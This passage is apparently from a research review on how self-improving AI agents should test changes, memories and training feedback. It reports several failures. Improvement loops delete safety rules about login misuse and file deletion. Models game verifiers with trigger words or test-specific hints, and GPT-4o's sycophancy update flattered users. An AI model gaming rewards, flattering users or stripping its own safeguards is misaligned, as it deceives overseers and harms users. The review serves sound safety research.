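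Detailed feedback may also help. Wang and colleagues let agents revise their harnesses while playing 25 unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, which scores progress and efficiency at each level. These agents averaged 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, while agents that refined their play using a fixed harness and the same budget averaged 43.3 and 21.1. Each agent adapted its harness to one game, so these gains do not show that a change would help on other games.

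It is uncertain how far the near-chance selection results extend. Zeng and colleagues tested selection among candidate skills only on Terminal-Bench and kept the model's weights fixed in all their experiments. Training that updates the weights works differently and may have a different resolution. Stronger models might also give steadier results, but in these experiments noise fell mainly when success rates approached 100%, leaving little room for improvement.

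Programs that solve a task directly are another possible exception. A loop that improves code for a graphics chip, for example, can run each version many times with little compute, and a deterministic program gives the same answer on the same input. Such loops have made steady gains, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but Zeng and colleagues did not test them. Even when the score is repeatable, a program can still earn a good one through a shortcut, such as running fast only on the test inputs.

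## What test should a lasting change pass before it is kept?

To avoid keeping changes that only looked better by luck, an agent can require a minimum strength of evidence before accepting a change. It is hard to set a minimum that rejects lucky changes over a long run without also rejecting most of the real improvements.

### Testing one change

PACE, the betting game described earlier, compares the old and new prompts on the same problems and keeps the new one if the wealth reaches 20. ZayxShawn tested it with small Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Every decision in the main experiments used the same 40 school mathematics problems. ZayxShawn then checked each accepted change on 120 other problems and counted it as false if accuracy had not risen.

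In one experiment, no large improvement was available. The table shows the average number of changes that three rules kept per run.

| Model size | Keep every higher score | Share of those that were false | Paired test with a fixed number of problems | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

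Keeping every higher score lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points, while PACE left it unchanged.

A rule that rejected every change would also have done well here. In another experiment, ZayxShawn therefore planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it raised accuracy by 57 or 74 points, depending on the model. PACE removed the instruction in every run and made no other changes. Keeping every change that raised the score led to about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. The fixed-size paired test again did as well as PACE, whose main advantage is that it can stop as soon as the evidence is clear.

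These planted gains are far larger than most real improvements. With 40 problems, the wealth can reach 20 only if the new prompt wins at least eight more comparisons than it loses, a lead of 20 points. So PACE would almost never accept a real gain of 5 points in this setup. The experiments also used one family of models and only three to five runs per condition.

### Testing a hundred changes

PACE limits the chance of accepting a given useless change to 5%. If an agent tries 100 useless changes, it could accept up to five of them on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of accepting at least one can be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

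One solution is to set an error budget for the whole run and give each test a share of it. If the total is δ, the k-th test can have an allowance of

δ / [k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), these shares never add up to more than δ, however many tests the agent runs. The chance of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it cannot exceed δ either, even if the tests are not independent.

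The table uses a total budget of 5%. It uses a stake of 0.5 for the straight wins and, in the last column, the best stake for a new version that wins 70% of informative comparisons.

| Test | Allowance | Wealth needed | Straight wins needed | Approximate comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test on its own | 5% | 20 | 8 | 36 |
| 1st in a run | 2.5% | 40 | 10 | 45 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 | 94 |
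| 100th | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 31 | 148 |

The 100th test requires about 10,000 times as much wealth as a single test but only four times as many comparisons, because wealth grows exponentially when the new version is better.

Reusing test tasks can also break the tests' assumption that a useless change is no more likely to win than to lose. An agent that knows which of the 40 problems it failed could add hints for those problems to its prompt, and the hints would win comparisons without helping on any other task. Drawing fresh tasks after the agent has finalised its proposal prevents this. The error budget is still needed, because testing 100 useless changes at 5% on fresh tasks would lead to up to five false acceptances on average. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) uses both safeguards. It confirms changes on reserved tasks, and its plan fixed the tests for later changes before those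 changes existed and limited the total error rate to 10.2%.

### Guarantees for a whole run

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical test and the shrinking budget above. Under their theorem, the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most δ, provided that each test is valid given everything that happened before it.

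Their simulations suggest that this guarantee can require more comparisons than it is worth. In one, a program tuned the settings of a numerical calculation over 2,000 runs. When it accepted changes after a quick check on eight tasks, 76.5% of runs included at least one useless or harmful change. With the whole-run budget, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%. But the runs needed nearly nine times as many comparisons, and an ordinary 5% test of each change did just as well with fewer comparisons than the whole-run budget.

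In four other simulated settings, the whole-run budget cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.4–4.0% to 0.2% or less. Nearly all the changes it blocked would have had no effect, rather than a harmful one. It also blocked some useful changes, so final performance was lower in all four settings. The only test on a real learning system was a single run with an image classifier, in which one change was accepted and another rejected.

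Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds a similar error budget into a larger agent system. Sengupta proves no new theorems and leaves open whether existing guarantees hold when an agent produces its own data and tests. In single runs on 52 coding tasks, the full system solved four more tasks with one model and five more with another. Those gains could be due to chance. They also don't show that testing changes to the harness helps, because Sengupta left that test out of the live system to save time.

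TRUST, the method in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), has a looser goal of limiting the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, instead of the chance of accepting even one. The allowance for each test is a fraction of the remaining budget multiplied by one more than the number of changes accepted so far, so tests can be less strict after several changes have been accepted. TRUST also counts a change as bad only if it lowers performance by at least a chosen tolerance.

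With the settings used in the experiments, the theorem allows up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lower the success rate by 10 points or more, and it does not limit smaller losses. It also assumes that reusing test tasks inflates scores by no more than a chosen amount, which the researchers do not know how to estimate from data.

The results were much better than the theorem requires. Gao and colleagues ran agents for 30 rounds on three benchmarks with two models, repeating each combination five times. The table shows averages over the six combinations, calculated from the published results. The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine use different formulas for the uncertainty in a score.

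| Rule | Accepted changes that did not help | Real improvements accepted | Final gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every higher score | 46% | 51% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1% | 8% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein formula | None accepted | 0% | 0.0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding formula | 0% | 1% | 2.8 |
| TRUST | 3% | 14% | 24.8 |

TRUST gained more than PACE in all six combinations. But simply keeping every change that scored higher ended only about a point behind TRUST on average and beat it in two combinations. Nearly half the changes kept this way were useless or harmful, but the available improvements were large enough to outweigh the bad ones.

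The poor results of the Statistical Gödel Machine come partly from its formulas. Even with all 200 validation tasks and a 5% error allowance, the Hoeffding formula requires an observed lead of 17 points, and that lead grows as the error budget shrinks. Wu and colleagues' current version can instead use a betting test, which may need less evidence.

### Protecting what already works

A higher average score can hide a loss on tasks the agent used to solve. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, split the effect of a change into its effect on failed tasks and its effect on solved ones. If the agent fails a share Z of tasks, the change is an overall improvement whenever

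gain from failed tasks > (1 − Z) × average change on solved tasks,

where the gain is measured in points of the overall success rate and every change on solved tasks counts as a possible loss. For example, if an agent fails 30% of tasks and a new prompt could lower its success on the others by 5 points, the possible loss is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points. The prompt has to fix more than 3.5/30, or about 12%, of the failures to be sure of an overall gain.

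A rule that reserves the full allowance for losses eventually blocks all progress. With the same 5-point allowance, an agent that already succeeds 96% of the time would have to gain more than 4.8 points, but it can gain at most 4 because it fails only 4% of its tasks. Cai and colleagues propose subtracting the candidate's measured losses, plus a margin for error, instead of the largest loss allowed.

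A change that improves an agent overall can still destroy one important ability. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) requires a change to produce a meaningful gain on at least one main objective and to pass a separate test for harm to each protected ability. The test for harm compares the candidate with a fixed reference version, not with the agent's latest version. Otherwise, ten changes that each lower an ability's score by 2 points could all pass a 3-point limit and together lower it by 20 points.

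Before a developer replaces the reference, the new one must pass a separate test against the old one, and any loss that test allows adds to the total allowed loss. With a 3-point limit for candidates and two replacements that each allow a 1-point loss, the agent can be at most 5 points below the original. This result is a theorem, but Lonkar tested the method only in simulations, not on an agent.

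One simulation shows why the test needs a reliable judge. Half the proposed changes lowered performance by 10 points, but the judge overrated every change by 25 points. Without a correction, 2,997 of 3,000 runs accepted at least one harmful change. No run did when the test estimated the judge's bias from a separate sample and corrected for it. But when that sample understated the bias, every run accepted a harmful change.

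Some harm does not appear in any test of the current agent. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied agents with four written safeguards against using another person's login details. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of two safeguards was enough on its own, so deleting one made almost no measurable difference. In one experiment, a loop that checked for new harm before accepting each change still deleted three safeguards. The resulting agent misused login details in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek, but in 57.5% when switched to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B.

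A paired test prevented loops from deleting safeguards because of a lucky score. Loops that kept every change that raised the score lost their protection in five of six runs, while loops with a paired test lost it in none. The paired test did not help when a safeguard lowered the success rate, because deleting the safeguard improved the only measure the test used. In a simulated computer-maintenance service, a rule to ask before deleting files lowered success by 15 points. Loops that tested changes on 20 tasks kept their protection in all six runs, but with 40 tasks per test, all six lost it because the larger test could detect the gain from removing the rule.

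More data therefore cannot replace a direct test for harm. So and colleagues suggest either preventing the agent from editing its safety rules or testing each candidate with one safeguard removed at a time. In a version of the maintenance service with a tight step limit, locking the one essential rule kept all six runs protected but lowered the success rate by 5 points.

### Do strict tests stop progress?

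The main objection to these tests is that they reject small but real improvements. On 40 tasks, So and colleagues found that a paired test accepted a real gain of 7.5 points only 8% of the time, while a rule that kept any change with a higher score accepted it 96% of the time. A gain of 7.5 points is three extra tasks out of 40, but the paired test needs at least five wins, even with no losses.

Cai and colleagues found a similar problem with real proposals. Their agents produced 288 outputs, mostly changes to the code that solves data-science problems, and only two passed validation on 48 tasks. On separate tasks, 26% to 39% of the outputs appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agent generated them. Those estimates are noisy, but further runs confirmed that one rejected change raised success on the separate tasks by at least 5.6 points.

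The problem gets worse as the error budget shrinks. In Wu and colleagues' simulated model, a test of up to 512 comparisons detected a version that wins 55% of comparisons 29% of the time at the 5% level, but only 5% of the time when it was the tenth test in a run. A better stake would help, but no test with the tenth test's error allowance and the same number of comparisons could detect that version more than 15% of the time. They also proved that if the evidence from each test has a fixed upper limit, the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is finite. With PACE's 40 problems and stake, even a candidate that won every comparison would fail if it were tested 744th or later.

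A strict test's value depends on how much harm bad proposals do. Suppose 20% of proposals gain 7.5 points and the rest lower the score. Keeping every change that scores higher gains 0.2 × 0.96 × 7.5 = 1.44 points per proposal from the good changes, compared with 0.12 for the paired test. In So and colleagues' experiments, keeping every change that scored higher also accepted 36% of edits that did nothing. If that rule accepts bad proposals at the same rate and the paired test accepts 5% of them, the paired test gives a better average result only when bad proposals lose more than about 5 points each. This calculation counts only the score, not lost safeguards.

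Developers can run strict tests with fewer comparisons by testing for larger effects, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Four changes worth 2 points each, tested together as one 8-point change, need about a sixteenth of the comparisons that one of them would need alone. This works only if the effects add up, and the combined test can miss a harmful change among useful ones.

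A quick screen on a few tasks can also remove weak candidates, so that the agent uses its error budget only on promising ones. In PACE's experiments with a planted instruction, early stopping used about 18% fewer evaluations than keeping every change that scored higher. But some guarantees still require many tests. By Lonkar's conservative formula, reliably confirming an effect 10 points above the required level takes about 85,000 test results per ability for the first candidate and 232,000 for the hundredth.

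Another option is to accept weaker evidence. When So and colleagues raised the paired test's error level from 5% to 20%, the test accepted 54% of the 7.5-point gains instead of 8%. It also accepted 17% of the deletions of redundant safeguards, so a looser test is suitable only if the agent cannot edit its safety rules and someone can undo a bad change.

### Staged release and rollback

A developer can limit the harm from a bad change by releasing it in stages. Under Lonkar's procedure, a candidate version that passes its tests first handles a small share of real tasks, with limited tools and permissions. The developer decides in advance what would end the trial and who can stop it. The candidate must not change itself during the trial, because the developer would then be observing an untested version. If the developer checks the results repeatedly, the trial needs either a statistical test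 that stays valid under repeated checking or fixed limits, such as a maximum number of errors.

A staged release lowers the evidence threshold by making mistakes easier to undo, but only for harm that someone notices. Suppose an agent handles 200 tasks a day, succeeds on 70% of them, and sends 10% of its tasks to a new version that succeeds on only 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the decline, with a 5% false alarm rate, the new version has to handle about 760 tasks, which takes 38 days. A short trial can catch a version that crashes or breaks rules often, but it will usually miss a small decline.

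Rollback also has to restore more than the old prompt. If the new version has reorganised the agent's memory, the developer needs a copy of the memory from before the change. The old prompt may also depend on earlier versions of the tools. Any later changes the agent tested on top of the faulty one need retesting. Restoring the old version cannot recall an email or reverse a payment, so Lonkar recommends identifying such actions before the trial and requiring approval for them.

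Lonkar also recommends classifying each change by risk before testing it. A change to a prompt's wording might need only a short trial, while a change to the agent's access to sensitive data or payments might need stricter limits on harm and a person's approval. Deciding this in advance prevents anyone from relaxing the rules because of a good test score.

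## How reliable must feedback be before it enters memory or training?

An agent that saves a note after one failed task relies on a single piece of feedback. If the feedback was wrong, the note is wrong too, and it may mislead the agent on every later task that uses it. Training that changes a model's weights usually draws on thousands of rewards. Each reward has only a small effect, so random mistakes can average out. A judge that scores the agent's work can therefore be too unreliable for memory but good enough for training.

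Suppose an agent that succeeds 70% of the time saves the note "this approach fails" whenever the login judge rejects a fix. About 23% of those notes would describe fixes that worked. If the same judge were used in training, it would reward about 900 of every 1,000 correct fixes and 200 of every 1,000 wrong ones, so training would still favour correct fixes.

### Trying a lesson before trusting it

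*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes StepLearn, a method in which an agent tries a lesson at once but trusts it only later. A small language model turns an informative step, such as an error message, into a lesson that records when it applies, what to do and what should happen as a result. For example, an agent that chose the wrong item in a shop might learn to check all the customer's requirements before choosing another. The agent can use this lesson from its next step, but only until the current attempt at the task ends.

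StepLearn also keeps a hidden copy of the lesson for testing. When the agent takes a relevant type of action in a later attempt, the system records the lesson's prediction before the action and compares it with the result. The attempt that produced the lesson does not count, and each later attempt counts only once. The agent can use the lesson permanently after correct predictions in at least two later attempts, if at least 67% of its tested predictions were right, so two right and one wrong (66.7%) is not enough.

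Zhao and colleagues tested StepLearn on 155 web tasks and 134 household tasks, with five attempts at each. The table compares its average success rate with those of EvoTest (the best alternative) and two reduced versions of StepLearn.

| Model and tasks | EvoTest | StepLearn | Lessons not used until trusted | Unhelpful lessons never removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, web | 55.6% | 59.9% | 56.8% | 57.0% |
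| GPT-5 mini, household | 71.3% | 84.0% | 81.8% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, web | 55.6% | 57.8% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, household | 83.9% | 88.1% | 87.2% | 84.2% |

Using lessons early helped in all four settings, and so did removing trusted lessons that later proved unhelpful. Without that removal, GPT-5 mini's success rate on household tasks fell from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth. The main experiments always required two correct predictions, so they do not show how much that requirement contributed.

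### What two confirmations are worth

Two confirmations can be weak evidence. Suppose a worthless lesson's predictions come true half the time by chance. Under StepLearn's rules for accepting and rejecting lessons, about 40% of such lessons would eventually become trusted, compared with about 97% of lessons whose predictions come true 90% of the time. Becoming trusted therefore multiplies the odds that a lesson is good by only about 2.4. This calculation assumes independent attempts, but some of StepLearn's later attempts repeat the same task.

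Hu and Huang (2026), in *Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution*, test an agent that repairs short data-reporting workflows. The agent is an ordinary program, not a language model. It starts using an action by default only after the action has been part of workflows that passed a full check on two different tasks. The action also needs a score of at least 0.7 under Laplace's rule of succession, (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes and n the number of attempts. Two successes and no failures give 0.75, so the score matters only if the action has failed at least once. After one failure the action needs four successes, and after two it needs six.

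After the simulated tools changed, 24 practice tasks raised the program's success on first submissions to 100%. But the simulation's checks made no errors, so one accepted task would have identified the right action as well as two did. The experiment does not show whether two accepted tasks are enough when the checks make mistakes.

Even an accurate verifier can't show whether a lesson helped, because it checks only whether the agent succeeded. An agent that already succeeds 95% of the time will succeed twice in a row about 90% of the time, even if the lesson makes no difference. In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) measured whether skills helped by running a model on 240 problems with and without a relevant skill.

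| | Correct without the skill | Wrong without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the skill | 204 | 23 |
| Wrong with the skill | 7 | 6 |

The model solved 227 problems with a skill, but it also solved 204 of those without one. The net gain was 16 problems, or 6.7 points. Guo and colleagues used these paired results to decide when to load a skill on 160 new problems. Their method loaded one 26.3% of the time and solved 91.3% of the problems, the same share as a language model that loaded one 98.8% of the time. Running each problem with and without a skill takes about twice as much computing as running it once, but this shows whether the skill makes a difference.

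### Bad lessons that lead to more bad lessons

Agents often see their old lessons when they write new ones, so a mistake in one lesson can spread to others. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks over five rounds. They compared a version of the agent that kept every skill it wrote with one that kept only skills that passed an acceptance test, which included checking for harm on 14 separate tasks.

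| Round | Success, every skill kept | Number of skills | Success, skills tested first | Number of skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of code led the agent to write two more, for merging and for reordering changes. After the researchers deleted the original, the agent still had the other two and kept failing four of seven related tasks. Overall, deleting the eight skills identified as sources of harm raised the success rate only from 50% to 52%. Also deleting the skills derived from them reversed a little over half of the 12-point decline.

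These figures are imprecise. With 50 tasks, a rise from 50% to 52% is one more task solved, and each round's confidence interval is about 30 points wide. The agent had also written its skills from these same tasks. Nearly half the decline remained after the researchers deleted the descendants, so chance or the number of skills may have contributed. Untested skills also do not always hurt performance. On a separate set of 200 shorter tasks, the agent with all 179 skills solved 65.5%, more than an agent with three handwritten skills (57.5%) but less than one with the tested skills (69.0%).

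Errors in one lesson can spread to later ones, which is still a good reason to test a lesson before others build on it. An agent can also record which memories were in its context when it wrote each new one, so that an operator who finds a bad lesson can check the later memories it may have influenced.

Long memories also increase token use on every task. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), one learned skill of 2,603 words increased token use by 195%, while a few lines written by people increased it by a median of 4%. One method's learned skills did not beat the human-written lines on five of seven benchmarks.

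### Options the agent stops trying

An agent that wrongly learns to do something can get bad results, which may lead it to stop, but if it wrongly learns to avoid something, it misses the experience that would correct the mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. They used it to explain why people and organisations can seem averse to risk and change when they are only repeating what has worked for them.

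Suppose a new search tool works 70% of the time and the old one 60%. A thousand agents each try the new tool once and abandon it if it fails. About 300 abandon it. If they considered all success rates equally likely beforehand, they now estimate its success rate at 33%. The other 700 keep using it and learn that the rate is about 70%. The average estimate across all the agents is 59%, 11 percentage points below the true rate.

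Agents would correct the opposite mistake. If the new tool worked only 50% of the time, agents whose first try succeeded would keep using it and discover that it was worse. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* explains that learners correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Some bias remains even if they keep using the less promising option, but less often.

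The remedy is to try rejected options again, but whether this is worthwhile depends on how many tasks lie ahead. Suppose an agent estimates the new tool's success rate at 33% after one failure, while the old tool succeeds 60% of the time. The agent expects ten more tries of the new tool to produce 10 × (0.60 − 0.33), or about 2.7, fewer successes than the old tool would. There is still a 16% chance that the new tool is better. Averaged over all possible success rates, knowing the true rate would gain the agent about 0.02 successes per later task, which is about 21 over 1,000 tasks but only 2 over 100. Ten more tries won't reveal the exact rate, but they can still be worthwhile for an agent with many tasks ahead.

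StepLearn partly avoids the problem because it tests hidden lessons against actions the agent takes anyway. But it keeps a record of lessons it has removed so that the agent does not immediately relearn them, which could make an unlucky removal last. An operator can reduce this risk by letting these records expire, especially after a change to the model or its tools.

### Why training can tolerate random errors

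In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question and a verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) calculates how verifier errors affect this process.

Let p be the share of answers that are wrong. The average reward is the verifier's pass rate, which the earlier formula gives as sensitivity − p × J, where J is again sensitivity + specificity − 1. The expected reward for a correct answer is the sensitivity, so it is above the average by p × J. The expected reward for a wrong answer is below the average by (1 − p) × J, so the two expected rewards differ by J.

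The training method divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so the gap becomes J/σ. The share of wrong answers then changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. The terms with p make learning slow when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If J is negative, they become more common, and if J is 0, there is no systematic change.

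Rad and colleagues tested how unreliable feedback affects training by adding random errors to the rewards for Python problems. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, five times in each condition. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training.

| J | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
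| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

If a verifier passes all correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only about 1.4, which is weak evidence for a single memory. The same verifier still improved the model when training combined many rewards.

In the theory, random errors slow learning but do not change its final result. The experiment could not confirm this because training stopped after 1,410 steps, while the noisy runs were still behind. In practice, a positive J is not always enough. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a case in which Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4.

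### A puzzling result at J = 0

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on short Python problems. They scored it by the average share of tests passed, with a penalty for answers without a code block. The model scored 0.487 before training.

One experiment combined five false positive rates with five false negative rates. When both were 50%, J was 0, yet the score peaked at 0.781. This seems to contradict the theory, but 0.781 was the best score at any point in training, and the experiment used only one random seed. The experiment also added no errors to the penalty for a missing code block. Many early answers ran out of space before reaching any code, so the model could improve its score by learning to finish, even if it learned nothing from the test results.

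The main experiment used three to six seeds per condition and, with a fixed probability, reversed all of a question's test results at once. The table gives the average score near the end of training.

| Chance of reversal | J | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

At J = 0, the score ended below its starting level on average and varied greatly between seeds, so the 0.781 figure is not evidence that a model can learn correct programming from uninformative verdicts. The results for smaller error rates are more encouraging, but the uncertainty at a 20% error rate allows a loss of up to 2.9 points, and all the scores come from the same 90 problems.

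The pattern of errors also mattered. With a 10% error rate, reversing results for individual answers gave a best score of 0.864, compared with 0.891 for reversing them for all 16 answers to a question as a group. Reversing whole groups leaves 90% of the comparisons between answers intact, whereas giving each answer its own 10% chance of reversal puts at least one error in about 81% of groups.

### Errors that a model can exploit

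A model can learn to trigger verifier errors that depend on what it writes, but not random errors, which do not favour any particular behaviour. Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it passes any answer containing the word "python", and 1% of wrong answers contain that word. Its specificity is 99% and J is 0.99. Answers with the word are always rewarded, so training makes them more common. Once every answer contains it, every answer passes, and specificity and J both fall to 0.

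*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested how reward errors affect training on arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained with accurate rewards reached 85.6% accuracy, while one trained with the "python" error fell to 0.6%. With an error triggered by opening with "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because it could earn more reward by answering correctly.

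Errors in real judges can have the same effect. In one experiment the survey covers, a judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Plesner and colleagues may have seen a milder case with a small language model as the judge. Its rewards kept rising while the true score fell from 0.704 to 0.652, though they ran this only once.

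A false positive does less harm if the model cannot learn to produce it. Gupta and Joshi describe weak programming tests that raised rewards during training by about 8 points but left accuracy on separate tests almost unchanged. False negatives usually slow learning, but a model may also learn to avoid them. For example, one model began answering in Chinese because the verifier rejected answers in English.

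Measuring J once before training cannot rule out a collapse. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward. Occasional use of a perfect verifier may not prevent collapse. In the arithmetic experiments, the perfect verifier had to be used at every second step to prevent it, and the model still produced the trigger.

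The survey found no studies of how verifier errors affect training on long agent tasks, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. It is therefore uncertain how much verifier error an agent's training can tolerate. But exploitable errors should be at least as risky when the agent can also edit its tests.

### When users reward agreement

Human feedback can also contain errors that a model learns to exploit. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been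 limiting sycophancy.

Collecting more ratings would not have corrected this kind of bias. Suppose that, when a user's plan is bad, 60% of users approve of an honest warning and 70% approve of encouragement. On those questions, J is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so training on the ratings makes honest warnings rarer. Users can usually tell a helpful answer from a useless one, so J may still be positive over all questions, and a developer who checked only the overall figure would miss the problem.

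OpenAI's pre-release tests shared part of this bias. The company gave the update to a small number of users and measured their ratings, preferences and usage, with positive results. Its other automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

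The release finished on a Friday. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.
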